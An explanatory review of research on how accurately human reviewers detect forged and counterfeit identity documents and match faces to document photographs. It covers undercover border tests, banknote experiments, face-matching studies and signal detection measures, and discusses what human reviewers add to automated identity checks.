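# Do human reviewers improve or degrade automated identity checks? Error rates of people checking identity documents

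## What an identity check decides and how errors are counted

In an identity check, an organisation decides whether a person is who they claim to be, usually by examining a passport, driving licence or identity card and comparing its photograph with the person's face. Software now does much of this work. For example, someone opening a bank account photographs their licence with a phone and takes a selfie. An automated check is software that judges whether the document is genuine, whether the face matches its photograph, or both. Many banks, border agencies and online services add a reviewer, a person who confirms or overrules the software's judgement.

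A service that already runs an automated check and is considering reviewers needs to compare software plus reviewer with software alone. Knowing how well people spot fakes, or whether they beat software, is not enough to decide, because the service will keep the software either way. Product certification does not supply the comparison the service needs. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) sets out the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login. Under these rules, laboratories test only the automated part of a product, because a sound test of manual checks would need its own design. A vendor may still sell the product with reviewers attached, but the certificate covers only the software.

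### Two questions, and a fraud that passes both

An identity check tests whether a document is authentic and whether it belongs to the person presenting it. The *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US standards agency NIST, treat these as separate steps. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* defines validation as confirming that the document is authentic, accurate and not too old to be accepted, and verification as confirming that the applicant is the person to whom the authority issued it.

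A document can pass one step and fail the other. A stolen passport is genuine, but its photograph shows someone other than the person carrying it. A counterfeit with its buyer's photograph will match the buyer's face as well as a genuine passport would. Error rates for face matching therefore don't measure how many counterfeits get through, and most figures quoted about "fake IDs" cover only face matching.

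The Council of the European Union keeps a public register of genuine travel documents called PRADO. Its *PRADO Glossary* (2022) contains a family tree of document fraud that Frontex, the EU's border agency, also uses. The tree divides first into false and authentic documents. Among the false ones, a counterfeit document is a complete imitation made outside the issuing authority, while a forged document is a genuine one that someone has altered, for example by swapping the photograph or a page, or by changing a date of birth. There are also pseudo documents, which imitate nothing real (such as a passport from a country that does not exist), and stolen blanks that a thief has filled in.

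Authentic documents can also be used for fraud. An impostor presents someone else's document, while other people obtain a real document by lying to the issuing authority. The glossary also includes expired and misused documents in this category, though using a student visa to come and work raises a question of entitlement more than of identity.

A real document obtained by fraud can pass both steps. From 2017 the National Crime Agency investigated Anthony Beard and Christopher Zietek, two Londoners who supplied British passports to fugitives for up to £20,000 each. They bought expired passports from vulnerable people who were about the customer's age and had similar features. Then they applied for new ones in those people's names with the customer's photograph, and paid others to countersign the forms. HM Passport Office issued the passports. Beard admitted supplying more than 70, but investigators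 believe the number was at least 108, according to ITV News' *London gang jailed for supplying fake UK passports to 'violent' fugitive criminals* (2023).

An examiner would have found real security printing and a photograph of the person standing at the desk. According to the National Crime Agency, Dutch police relied on one such passport, thought they had identified the holder, and could not find the person again. Skill at checking the document or matching the face would not have helped them, because the evidence was in older records such as the previous passport's photograph. The British government's guide, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *How to check someone's identity (1.0) pre-release* (2026), also lists a check on whether the claimed identity has a history. These passports would probably have passed that too, since the names belonged to real people. A morph is a photograph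 blended from two people's faces so that both can pass as its subject. If the issuing authority accepts one with an application, the resulting passport presents much the same problem.

Frontex expects smuggling networks to answer the EU's new electronic border records with false documents, fraudulently obtained ones and impostors alike, VisasNews reported.

### What each examiner can get at

A person holding the card can check more features than someone who sees only an image of it. *Guidance on examining identity documents (accessible)*, from the UK Home Office's National Document Fraud Unit, mostly describes features to check by touching the document, tilting it or shining light on it. Raised ink has a texture that a finger can feel. Colour-shifting ink changes as the card tilts. A real watermark shows subtle lighter and darker areas when lit from behind, and security paper stays dull under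 ultraviolet light, while ordinary paper glows. In one counterfeit Greek passport, the supposedly random security fibres were in the same place on two pages, which cannot happen in a genuine passport. In a forged Portuguese passport, the substituted photograph glowed under ultraviolet light because the forger had printed it on commercial paper.

The person examining the document also has its bearer in front of them. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO FAQ* advises examiners to compare the bearer's face with the photograph first, then check age, height and signature, before turning to the security features.

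A reviewer who has only a phone image cannot feel the document or check features that need special light. NIST accordingly accepts "visual and tactile inspection" on site but only visual inspection at a distance. The British guide allows a remote examiner to confirm visible features such as background printing, fonts and holograms if the applicant takes the picture or video during the check rather than uploading an old one. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, point out that phone cameras add distortion, blur and compression. They also distinguish fakes held up to a camera from fakes fed into the system as digital files. With a digital file, there may never have been a physical card with paper and ink to examine. Working remotely affects the face comparison less, because the reviewer can use a selfie or video instead of the live face, but the reviewer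 can no longer judge height.

A program working from the same phone image lacks the same evidence, but it can measure camera sensor noise and the moiré patterns that appear when someone photographs a screen. It can also test whether the check digits agree with the printed fields. To compare two face images, it computes a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a set value, called the match threshold.

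The main advantage of an automated check is that it can verify a passport's chip, which a person cannot do by eye. The chip carries a digital signature, and a program with a reader and the right keys can confirm that the data came from the issuing authority and that nobody has altered them since. But many documents, such as US driving licences, have no such chip, and many remote services cannot read one. A valid signature is also no evidence of who is holding the passport.

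None of these examiners can tell from the document itself that someone obtained it by fraud.

### Where the reviewer stands

A service can add a human reviewer to an automated check in several ways. In one, the person and the program judge the same case independently, and a rule merges their decisions. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, call this pooled work. They contrast it with sequential work, in which the person reviews the program's decision. Sequential reviewers may check every automated decision or, in selective review, only those on which the software is uncertain. When a reviewer reverses the automated decision, this is called an override, and it may be right or wrong.

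Independent judging requires a full human decision for every applicant, but it keeps the software's answer from swaying the reviewer. Reviewing every decision the software makes exposes people to that influence. Selective review requires the least human work, but a fake that the software passes with high confidence never reaches a person.

Experiments do not always fit one arrangement. Edakoth and colleagues took pairs of different people whom commercial face recognition software would wrongly match, and asked volunteers to judge them without seeing the software's decision. They measured how well people can spot the software's mistakes, but not how people behave when the word "match" is already on the screen.

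### Counting errors

The false accept rate is the share of fraudulent cases that a check passes as genuine. The false reject rate is the share of genuine cases that it refuses. The FIDO Alliance computes both rates this way for documents, and counts a genuine document as refused if the software fails on every attempt to extract its data. Each rate has its own denominator, so unlike overall accuracy, neither depends arithmetically on prevalence, which is the share of all cases presented that are fraudulent.

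Take 10,000 applicants, 100 of them fraudulent, which is a prevalence of 1%. The checks in the table are hypothetical.

| Check | Fraudulent applicants passed (of 100) | Genuine applicants refused (of 9,900) | False accept rate | False reject rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 100 | 400 | 100% | 4.0% | 95% |
| Check B | 10 | 490 | 10% | 4.9% | 95% |
| Pass everyone | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

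A vendor could truthfully describe both A and B as 95% accurate. Check B stops 90 of the 100 frauds, while Check A stops none and turns away 400 honest people. Passing everyone without checking would be more accurate than either, at 99%, because almost all applicants are genuine. If a laboratory ran the same two checks on a test set that was half fraudulent, B would score 92.5% and A would score 48%. An accuracy figure is close to useless without the prevalence of fraud, and a reader who finds one should look for the two error rates.

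Prevalence also differs within one service, depending on whether a reviewer sees refusals or acceptances. Check B refuses 580 people, of whom 90 are fraudulent, so a reviewer of refusals sees about five honest applicants for every fraud. A reviewer of B's acceptances would have to go through 9,420 cases to find the remaining 10 frauds, or one in 942. The low prevalence also makes each fraud harder to catch, since people tend to miss a larger share of fakes when fakes are rare.

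### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer who starts refusing more people will let fewer frauds through but turn away more honest applicants, without getting any better at telling the two apart. Researchers who study human judgement use signal detection theory to separate this ability from the tendency to refuse. Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), measures how well a reviewer distinguishes frauds from honest applicants, and the response criterion, c, measures how far the reviewer leans towards accepting or refusing.

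For faces, take "same person" as the positive answer. The true positive rate is then the share of genuine pairs that the judge calls the same person, or one minus the false reject rate. The false positive rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that the judge calls the same, which is the false accept rate. The formulas are:

d' = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −[z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)] / 2

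The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who says "same" equally often to same-person and different-person pairs has a d' of zero, which is no better than guessing. A positive c means a lean towards "different people", and a negative c means a lean towards "same person". For documents, "genuine" replaces "same person". Treating "fraud" as the positive answer reverses the sign of c but leaves d' unchanged.

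Edakoth and colleagues provide numbers for a worked example. Their 801 volunteers, none of whom received training for the task, said "same person" to 67% of the pairs that did show one person. They said it to 8.5% of the different-person pairs in the group that the software itself had scored as least alike. From a table of the normal curve, z(0.67) is 0.44 and z(0.085) is −1.37. Then:

d' = 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81

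c = −[0.44 + (−1.37)] / 2 = 0.93 / 2 ≈ 0.47

The published values are 1.81 and 0.46; the small difference in c comes from rounding. These volunteers could tell the pairs apart moderately well and leaned clearly towards answering "different". The experiment may have produced part of that lean. Nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. They also counted "I am not sure" as "different".

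With the same d' but no lean toward either answer, the volunteers would have wrongly rejected about 18% of the genuine pairs, down from 33%, and wrongly accepted about 18% of the false ones, more than double the actual rate. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each kind of error harms the service, which neither statistic measures.

A service can reduce false accepts by raising the match threshold in its software, which increases false rejects but requires no extra staff. A reviewer who merely leans towards refusal has the same effect but costs more. A fair test of adding reviewers therefore tunes the software alone to the same false reject rate as the software and reviewer together, then compares how many frauds each lets through.

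## How well people detect forged and counterfeit documents

To make that comparison for documents, a service needs to know how many fakes its reviewers pass and how many genuine cards they refuse. Hardly any published research measures either rate. Psychologists have run many controlled experiments on faces, but the evidence on documents is limited to a few exercises by border agencies, some undercover tests, audits of seized papers, and laboratory work on banknotes, which share many security features with passports.

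### Officers and machines at the same task

*Document Fraud Detection at the Border* (Gariup and Soederlind, 2013) gives preliminary observations on how people and machines perform at detecting document fraud, and Gariup later wrote with Piskorski about how the two interact. The exercise with the most useful design is Document Challenge II, which Frontex organised with police, border and forensic units from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal. It simulated the first line of border control, where officers see every traveller briefly and send doubtful cases for closer examination. The exercise involved 39 border officers, seven document inspection systems and 213 documents.

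Testing people and machines on the same task lets researchers compare their error rates. Using the same documents for both also shows whether they miss the same fakes, which matters more to a service that already has software. A reviewer who catches 90% of fakes adds nothing if the software catches those same ones. But Frontex's public account of the exercise gives no detection or false alarm rates for either the officers or the systems. Border agencies may have good reason to withhold such figures, since forgers could use them to learn what gets through.

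### Undercover tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested working border officers with counterfeit documents. GAO's *Border Security* (2008) reports the results of undercover attempts to enter the United States between September 2002 and May 2006. Investigators carried false driving licences, birth certificates and passports that they had made with publicly available software and materials. They succeeded in 39 of 42 attempts (93%).

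That percentage includes six crossings where the investigators showed no document at all, so it is not a miss rate for fake documents. GAO lists each crossing separately, and in that list the investigators presented false papers 36 times and got in 33 times. Only one of the three refusals came from an officer who noticed something wrong with a document. GAO believes the other two, both on arrival from Jamaica, happened because that first incident had alerted the border agency to the tests. Excluding those two, officers caught one of 34 sets of false papers.

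The one they caught included an expired passport with a substituted photograph, so it was forged, not counterfeit. But an investigator entered through both California and Texas on a similar document, an expired, altered diplomatic passport (Kutz, 2006, *Border Security*).

Kutz also reports that many officers barely examined the papers. In Texas, an investigator offered to show identification and was taking a counterfeit licence out of his wallet when the officer told him, "That's fine, you can go." In Washington State, an officer looked briefly at two licences and asked about the trip. Officers in Michigan and Idaho also asked for birth certificates and checked that the names and dates matched those on the licences. They matched because GAO had made both documents. Comparing documents catches careless fraud, but not a consistent set of counterfeits.

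These tests prove that officers can repeatedly miss fakes, including those made without specialist equipment, but they don't establish a detection rate. GAO did not choose the ports by random sampling, and its investigators often crossed in pairs, so the 34 crossings were not independent trials. Even if they had been independent trials at randomly chosen ports, one catch would be compatible with a true detection rate as high as 15%. In 2006, investigators presented false papers 15 times but used only two sets of documents, so an unusually good or bad set could have skewed the whole year's result. GAO also did not record how often the same officers turned away people with genuine papers, so the false reject rate is unknown.

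The rules have also changed since the tests, when US citizens returning by land could legally enter on their word alone. A Homeland Security spokesman told the Sun Journal (2006) that agents sometimes could not verify the more than 8,000 kinds of acceptable identification without significantly slowing traffic. Since January 2008, adults have had to prove both identity and citizenship. GAO warns against applying its results to the new procedures.

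Licensing officials, like border officers, missed GAO's fakes. GAO's Robert Cramer told the Senate Finance Committee that investigators had used counterfeit driving licences to obtain genuine ones in seven states and the District of Columbia. Like the passports that Beard and Zietek supplied, the new licences would pass any document examination.

More recent GAO tests more closely resemble the checks an online service makes. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented applicants for subsidised health insurance. Two applied through the federal website HealthCare.gov and failed its online identity check. GAO had expected this, because the website bases its questions on an applicant's credit report and invented people have none. The investigators then sent in fictitious identity documents, and the insurance marketplace cleared both applicants to continue.

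It is unclear whether a person or a program examined those documents, or how closely. In another case, the marketplace said it had verified an applicant's income from the documentation submitted, although GAO had submitted none, so at least one approval involved no judgement about a document. A covert test measures the whole approval process, and a failure may be weak evidence about the reviewer's skill.

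### Counting the fakes that officers catch

Agencies publish how many fakes they find. GAO's *Border Security* (2007) reports that officers at US ports of entry intercepted more than 21,000 fraudulent US passports and visas in fiscal year 2006. Biometric Update's *Inspector General finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents* reports that officers and Border Patrol agents identified 7,754 fraudulent documents of many kinds across the three fiscal years from 2022 to 2024. The two counts may not cover the same things. Even if they do, the drop could come from fewer fakes or more misses, and we can't tell which because neither count includes the documents that got through.

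The later figure comes from an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general of how US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) handles false documents. The auditors sampled 60 migrants whom officers suspected of using fraudulent papers. CBP let 47 of them (78%) into the country. Officers had already become suspicious in all 60 cases, so this is not a miss rate. The migrants were let in for other reasons, such as a shortage of detention space or a claim for asylum.

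The audit includes one direct observation of inspectors missing fraudulent papers. At Nogales, Arizona, a person carrying them passed the first inspection in a vehicle lane, and officers flagged the papers only at a secondary inspection.

The findings on why officers might fail to improve are more useful. CBP had no agency-wide requirement for refresher training on fraudulent documents. Its document analysis unit had tried to make two courses mandatory without the necessary approval, so the training system never listed them as required and many officers never took them. In 23 of the 60 cases, the suspect document never reached that unit, which uses seized fakes to follow trends and train staff. Some agents said they had handed fakes back to the people who brought them. DHS OIG (2025), the inspector general's office, recommended mandatory and recurring training. CBP promised to require an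 updated course by the end of January 2026. According to The Washington Times (2025), the agency said it had fixed a related failure to note fraud in migrants' files.

GAO had found similar gaps in 2007. Officers had received no samples of the new electronic passport before travellers began presenting it, so they did not know how a genuine one should look and feel. Examiners without this knowledge may reject genuine passports as well as accept false ones.

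### Banknotes as the nearest laboratory parallel

In banknote experiments, researchers know which notes are genuine, so they can count both the counterfeits people miss and the genuine notes they reject, which the field evidence does not allow. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) mixed 20 counterfeit euro notes with 40 used genuine ones. The Dutch central bank provided the counterfeits, each of which had fooled at least one person. In one experiment, participants saw photographs of the notes on a screen for half a second, one second or up to ten seconds. In another, different participants handled the notes, some while blindfolded. Both experiments included members of the public and central bank staff who worked on counterfeits.

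The public did poorly with photographs. When they saw a photograph for half a second, their sensitivity (d') was 0.86; van der Horst and colleagues consider 1.25 reasonably good. Looking for longer did not reliably help. People who could both see and handle a banknote did far better, and improved further with more time. The experts outperformed the public in both experiments without taking longer to answer.

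The table converts each d' value into the error rate, equal for fakes and genuine notes, of a judge with no bias toward either answer. The participants were biased, so these are not the observed error rates. Two rows come from *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021), where each fake was an image of a genuine note with one counterfeit feature inserted.

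| Judges and material | Experiment | d' | Error rate with no lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, image for one second, one false feature | van der Horst and colleagues, 2021 | 0.39 | 42% |
| Public, image for half a second | van der Horst and colleagues, 2020 | 0.86 | 33% |
| Students, image with unlimited time, one false feature | van der Horst and colleagues, 2021 | 1.73 | 19% |
| Public, note in hand for about a second | van der Horst and colleagues, 2020 | about 1.8 | 18% |
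| Public, note in hand for up to ten seconds | van der Horst and colleagues, 2020 | about 2.4 | 12% |

Holding the note gives a large advantage, but the estimate comes from just 15 members of the public and combines several effects. Someone holding a note can feel the paper and tilt the hologram, while the photographs showed only the front, lit so that the watermark was hardly visible. An earlier experiment with Canadian notes, described by van der Horst and colleagues, separated sight from touch better. Participants detected 87% of counterfeits by sight alone, with the notes in plastic sleeves, 74% by touch alone, and 92% with both. If that pattern holds more widely, much of the accuracy people lose on a screen is due to missing visual information, and a better picture could recover some of it.

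The effect of viewing time is harder to assess. Viewing a photograph for ten seconds gave no clear benefit over half a second in 2020, but the students in 2021, who had unlimited time, did far better than the public had done in one second. The students also differed from the public in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time. Extra time may also help more when reviewers have to find a single false feature than when a fake is a crude copy that looks wrong at once.

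Both of these studies used far more fakes than people encounter in a shop. *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* came closer to normal conditions by having 26 British adults judge 35 five-pound notes in sequence, without touching them. Only two notes were counterfeit, one after 20 genuine notes and the other at the end. Participants accepted 35% of the counterfeits and rejected 14.5% of the genuine notes. Three of the 26 missed both fakes. The average d' was 1.79, but individual scores are very rough with only two fakes per person. Pooling everyone's answers gives a d' of about 1.45.

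If reviewers made errors at those rates in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants with 100 frauds, they would stop 65 frauds and refuse about 1,440 honest people. Having such a reviewer check every case would do most services more harm than good, even though the reviewer is clearly better than chance at telling real documents from fake ones.

### What happens when people expect fakes

Van der Horst and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment partly to test whether expecting more fakes improves detection. Before each block of images, they told 422 members of a Dutch survey panel that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be fake, though the true share was always half. When participants expected more fakes, they caught more but also called more genuine notes counterfeit, and their ability to tell the two apart (d') did not reliably change. The warning seems to have changed only their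 caution, though the measured shift in caution was not statistically significant.

The effect was clearer among the 66 psychology students who repeated the task with unlimited time. They also seem to have distinguished genuine from counterfeit notes somewhat better when they trusted the notes less. Perhaps a warning prompts people to search harder, which helps only if they have time. A manager who tells reviewers that fraud is rising should expect them to catch more fraud but also to refuse more honest applicants. If the reviewers are not rushed, the manager can also hope for some improvement in how well they tell the two apart.

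People who suspect a document is fake still need to know what to look for. Van der Horst and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which 69% of people knew that euro notes have a watermark but only 6% knew what it shows. In their experiment, people who had handled cash at work did no better than anyone else. The central bank experts in the 2020 study had regular contact with known counterfeits, which cashiers usually lack. This makes the failure of seized documents to reach CBP's analysis unit look more serious than a filing error.

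### Where the parallel breaks down

A Dutch shopper regularly handles the same few banknote designs, while a document reviewer may be seeing a particular country's identity card for the first time. This unfamiliarity should make fake documents harder to detect than fake banknotes. However, reviewers are paid to look, can open a reference image of the genuine document, and can check whether the personal details, which banknotes lack, are consistent.

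The fakes also differ. Most of the Dutch counterfeits were plain photocopies, some with an imitation foil attached, and it is unclear whether they were easier to spot than the false documents a bank receives. A forged document is mostly genuine, so it has more in common with the 2021 images that contained a single false feature. The survey panel's d' of 0.39 on those images suggests that forged documents may be harder to detect than counterfeits, but the panel was untrained and had one second to look.

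So the banknote results are better evidence of what raises or lowers error rates than of the rates themselves. Document reviewers, too, will probably do better with the object than with a picture of it, specialists will probably beat novices, and warnings will probably increase false alarms. But neither the 35% figure nor any other from these experiments is a sound estimate of the share of fake passports that a trained reviewer would miss. Controlled tests of document validation software have begun to measure the software's performance for comparison.

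### Judging a document from an image

Reviewers at online services see only a picture of the document, and the public judged banknotes poorly from pictures. Reviewers can't feel the document or examine it under special light, and a still picture also hides anything that changes as the document tilts. Video should help with that, but the banknote research hardly tests it. In *Banknote authenticity is signalled by rapid neural responses*, 23 adults watched clips of notes turning slightly, and their d' was about 0.95, close to the Dutch public's result with still pictures. However, each clip lasted only 0.3 seconds, and a reviewer could watch a document being tilted for much longer.

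These losses matter more when a fake exists only as an image. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, examined documents produced by publicly available AI image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana. The better results had believable layouts and colours and would look plausible at first glance. Up close, they lacked the fine texture of real printing and engraving. The generators also distorted small lettering and smoothed over delicate background patterns. Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk that AI fakes will fool a forensic examiner.

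One specialist carried out this inspection, and it contains no error rates. Vinogradov knew that the images were artificial, and finding flaws in a known fake is easier than picking out a fake from a queue of genuine documents. The findings also cover only the generators that were public in January 2026, used without modification, and newer ones may do better.

The gap between general appearance and fine detail matters most for reviewers without specialist training. Vinogradov points out that everyone has spent a lifetime looking at faces, but few people have studied how a passport is printed. An untrained reviewer is likely to rely on whether the document looks right overall, which is what the generators imitate best. Van der Horst and colleagues found that the public's judgement of a photographed banknote also depended largely on the first glance. Vinogradov suspects that some verification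 services rely on overall appearance too, since manipulated documents have been used to open real accounts.

A trained reviewer can look for the missing detail only if the picture is clear enough to show it. Blur, poor lighting, low resolution and compression remove fine texture from images of both genuine and false documents. Vinogradov argues that past a certain point, neither a person nor a program can reach a reliable conclusion. A service can insist on sharper pictures or ask for a short video of the document being tilted, and either would give reviewers more detail to examine. Some honest applicants with old phones will then fail to produce an acceptable image, and the service has to count them as false rejects.

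## How well people match a face to the photograph on a document

After accepting a document as genuine, a reviewer must still decide whether it belongs to the person presenting it. Most people expect this to be the easier half of the job. They recognise friends in bad light, after a haircut or in a blurred snapshot, and *Polling clerks' errors in face matching* (Burton, Dimmock and Salton, 2026) argues that this success misleads them into expecting to do as well with strangers.

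People have seen a familiar face from many angles and in different lighting. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, draw on a theory that this exposure gradually builds a memory of the face that does not depend on any one view. With a stranger, the viewer has only the images at hand, and a change of camera, angle or lighting can make two images of the same person look like different people. The passage of time can have the same effect, and a passport photograph may be ten years old. Accuracy falls by around 20% when the two photographs were taken months apart rather than on the same day, according to a review by Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018), *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*.

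People find out quickly when they mistake a stranger for a friend, but an officer who lets an impostor through rarely learns of the mistake.

### Cashiers, passport officers and polling clerks

Kemp, Towell and Pike tested photo credit cards in a London supermarket and published the study in 1997. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* (1995) reported the results when Kemp first presented them. Forty-four students each shopped with four cards. One card showed the student as they looked that day, one showed the student with cosmetic changes, one showed a different person who resembled the student, and one showed a different person who did not. The six cashiers worked there regularly and knew that some cards would be fraudulent.

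They accepted 64% of the cards that showed a similar-looking stranger and 35% of those that showed someone who looked quite different. They also refused 14% of the valid cards. For the similar-looking strangers, these rates give a d' of only about 0.7, with a strong bias towards accepting. The result for similar-looking strangers is more relevant to fraud, since a thief with several stolen cards would use the one whose photo looked most like them. Some banks said that photo cards had reduced fraud, and even a weak check may deter some thieves.

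Passport officers receive training and compare faces for a living. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 30 of them at their desks in the Sydney Passport Office. Student volunteers approached each desk and handed over a code. When the officer typed it in, a laptop showed either that student's photograph or one of a similar-looking student. The students did not know which would appear, so they could not give the answer away. The officers had ten seconds to look. They accepted 14% of the false photographs and refused 6% of the valid ones, and those with longer service did no better.

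Real impostors might well have got through more often. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers chose lookalikes from only 17 students of each sex, while a criminal can look through more passports to find a similar face.

White and colleagues could not compare the officers with untrained people on the live test, because the students who acted as applicants could not return for a second live session. Their finding that officers are no better than students comes from an on-screen test about two years later, which paired new photographs of the same volunteers with either the old experimental photographs or official identity photographs. The 27 officers took much longer over each pair than the 38 students, but did better in only one of the four conditions, which was recognising that a new photograph and an official one showed the same person. Across both groups, people wrongly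 accepted about 11% of the pairs that showed different people and wrongly rejected 29% of those that showed the same person. The older photographs made it harder to recognise that a pair showed the same person.

An online service that compares a selfie with a licence photograph is closer to this second test. Suppose its reviewers checked the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example, and all 100 frauds were impostors. At the second test's error rates, they would pass about 11 impostors and refuse about 2,900 honest people. At the live test's rates, they would pass 14 impostors and refuse about 600 honest people. Neither estimate accounts for how people's answers change when impostors are rare.

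Burton and colleagues studied polling clerks, who had far less preparation. These clerks, hired by councils for the day, checked voters' photo identification in the 2024 general election, the first in which it was required across Britain. Several months later, 57 of them and 50 students took two standard tests online, each with 40 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses good photographs taken on the same day, the clerks were wrong on 16% of pairs. On the Kent Face Matching Test, which pairs a studio photograph with one from a student identity card taken months earlier or later, they were wrong on 36%. The students had similar error rates of 15% and 37%.

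The University of York's *UK polling clerks struggle to spot fake IDs, study reveals* (2026) reports a 36% error rate for clerks matching faces. This figure combines false accepts with false rejects, which Burton and colleagues do not report separately, and the clerks examined no documents. The study is good evidence that polling clerks match faces no better than other people, but it does not show what share of fake documents they accept or how many impostors could vote.

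### Do these tests exaggerate the errors?

Matching a live person to a photograph ought to be easier than matching two cropped photographs, because the person moves, turns and speaks. Live experiments can test this. In one of the largest, reported in *Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019), student volunteers stopped 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each of them one passport-sized photograph and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" Some of the photographs were digital blends, discussed below. When the photograph showed the volunteer, 83% of people said yes, compared with 16% when it showed a lookalike.

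The table sets the live results beside two tests on a screen. The d' values are calculated from each group's average error rates.

| Study | Judges | Comparison | False accept rate | False reject rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp, Towell and Pike | Cashiers | Live shopper, similar stranger's card | 64% | 14% | 0.7 |
| Kemp, Towell and Pike | Cashiers | Live shopper, dissimilar stranger's card | 35% | 14% | 1.5 |
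| Kramer and colleagues | People on a campus | Live volunteer, photograph weeks old | 16% | 17% | 2.0 |
| White and colleagues | Passport officers | Live applicant, photograph days old | 14% | 6% | 2.6 |
| White and colleagues | Officers and students | New photograph and older one | 11% | 29% | 1.8 |
| Bobak and colleagues | Volunteers | Two photographs from the same day | 12% | 9% | 2.6 |

The results of live tests overlap with those of tests on screens, so matching is still not easy when the person is present. The age of the photograph and the choice of lookalike seem to matter at least as much as the person's presence. For example, in the two tests by White and colleagues, the officers refused far fewer genuine people in the live test, but that test also used much more recent photographs.

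Volunteers may not try as hard as someone guarding a border, so Bobak and colleagues offered one group of 20 people an extra £1 for every ten percentage points they scored above chance. The bonus group got 87.9% of pairs right, against 87.4% for a group without the bonus. They rejected fewer genuine pairs (4% against 9%) but accepted more false ones (15% against 12%). The bonus seems to have made people readier to say "same person" but no better at the task.

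Some features of real checks should make errors more common than in these experiments. Lander and colleagues cite evidence that people miss more mismatches when the photograph is in an identity document than when it stands alone, and real officers work through long queues. But officers can also ask questions or send a traveller they doubt to a colleague, which may reduce errors. As with false documents, no agency can count the impostors it misses. Because of these differences, neither 14% nor 36% can be treated as the rate at any particular desk, but there is little reason to think that the true rates are low.

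### Who does better

Accuracy differs far more between individuals than between occupations. Lander and colleagues report that scores among the public on the Glasgow test range from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 100%. The Sydney passport officers averaged 79% on it, slightly below the public's 81%, but ranged from below 60% to 95%. An officer with over 20 years' experience scored lowest, and one of the least experienced scored highest. Older polling clerks tended to score lower than younger ones, though age explained less than a tenth of the variation.

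Forensic facial examiners do seem to stand out from other occupations. They compare photographs feature by feature for police and courts, often taking far longer than a border check allows. Bobak and colleagues describe a study in which examiners beat students on three tests. The examiners' lead over colleagues at the same organisation who did no face matching was less consistent, so the students' lack of interest may explain some of the gap between students and examiners. Burton and colleagues add that examiners do not beat novices in every study and still make plenty of errors. It is also unclear how much of the examiners' advantage comes from training, since people who are good with faces may be more likely to take up the work and stay in it.

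Super-recognisers have an exceptional memory for faces, usually without any training. Bobak and colleagues gave seven of them the long version of the Glasgow test, which has 168 pairs. They scored 97.4%, wrongly accepting about 2% of the pairs showing different people and rejecting 3% of the pairs showing the same person. As a group, they also beat ordinary volunteers on a harder test that used male models whose appearance changed between photographs. These seven were highly selected, having contacted the laboratory after media coverage and then passed a demanding face memory test.

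For a service hiring reviewers, this suggests testing applicants and choosing the best, though a short test may not be enough. When Bobak and colleagues compared each of the seven super-recognisers with ordinary volunteers, only two clearly stood out on both tests. Lander and colleagues report that many people do well on one day and worse on another, and that scores on an easy and a hard matching test are only moderately correlated (0.45). They recommend thorough testing over a longer period.

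It is also uncertain how well such tests predict performance at work. Burton and colleagues consider the correlation high. Among 28 Sydney officers, however, Glasgow scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with success at catching live impostors and did not predict how often officers accepted genuine applicants. The second result may mean little, because nearly all the officers did well with genuine applicants. If full selection is impractical, Burton and colleagues suggest at least excluding the worst performers, which requires a less precise test.

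### What training changes

Experience without feedback does little to improve accuracy. The Sydney officers had averaged more than eight years in the job, and nearly all had taken a short course that taught them to "break the face into parts and compare each segment", but neither the experience nor the course seems to have helped much.

Professional courses have a similar record. Burton and colleagues describe a study by Towler and others that tested nearly 400 people before and after courses for international security agencies. Most of the courses had no effect on accuracy, and the longest produced a very small improvement on some tests. Yet 93% of attendees believed they had improved. A course that raises confidence but not accuracy could do harm, especially where reviewers can overrule software.

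Feedback has better support. In several of the experiments that Lander and colleagues review, telling people after each pair whether they were right modestly improved their accuracy. Accuracy also improves when people have to compare individual features before answering. The Sydney course taught much the same method and failed, perhaps because officers stop using it once the course is over. If so, a form that requires the comparison in every case would work better than a course. Bobak and colleagues also mention small gains when two people decide together, which needs no training but doubles the staff time.

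Most of the successful experiments were short. One longer programme, spread over several days, raised accuracy by about 5%, but the benefit did not carry over to faces outside the training set, and reviewers see only such faces at work. Lander and colleagues suspect that short training shows people which features to use without improving their perception of faces. Feedback is also hard to provide at work, because a service seldom learns which of its accepted customers were impostors. To give reviewers feedback, it would have to mix in test cases with known answers.

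### Photographs blended from two faces

All these experiments used unaltered photographs. A morph, which blends the faces of two people, is harder to judge because it resembles the person presenting it. Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 volunteers to compare a face with a passport photograph on a screen. The volunteers, who had not been told that morphs existed, accepted 68% of the photographs that blended the two people equally, compared with 8% of those that showed someone else.

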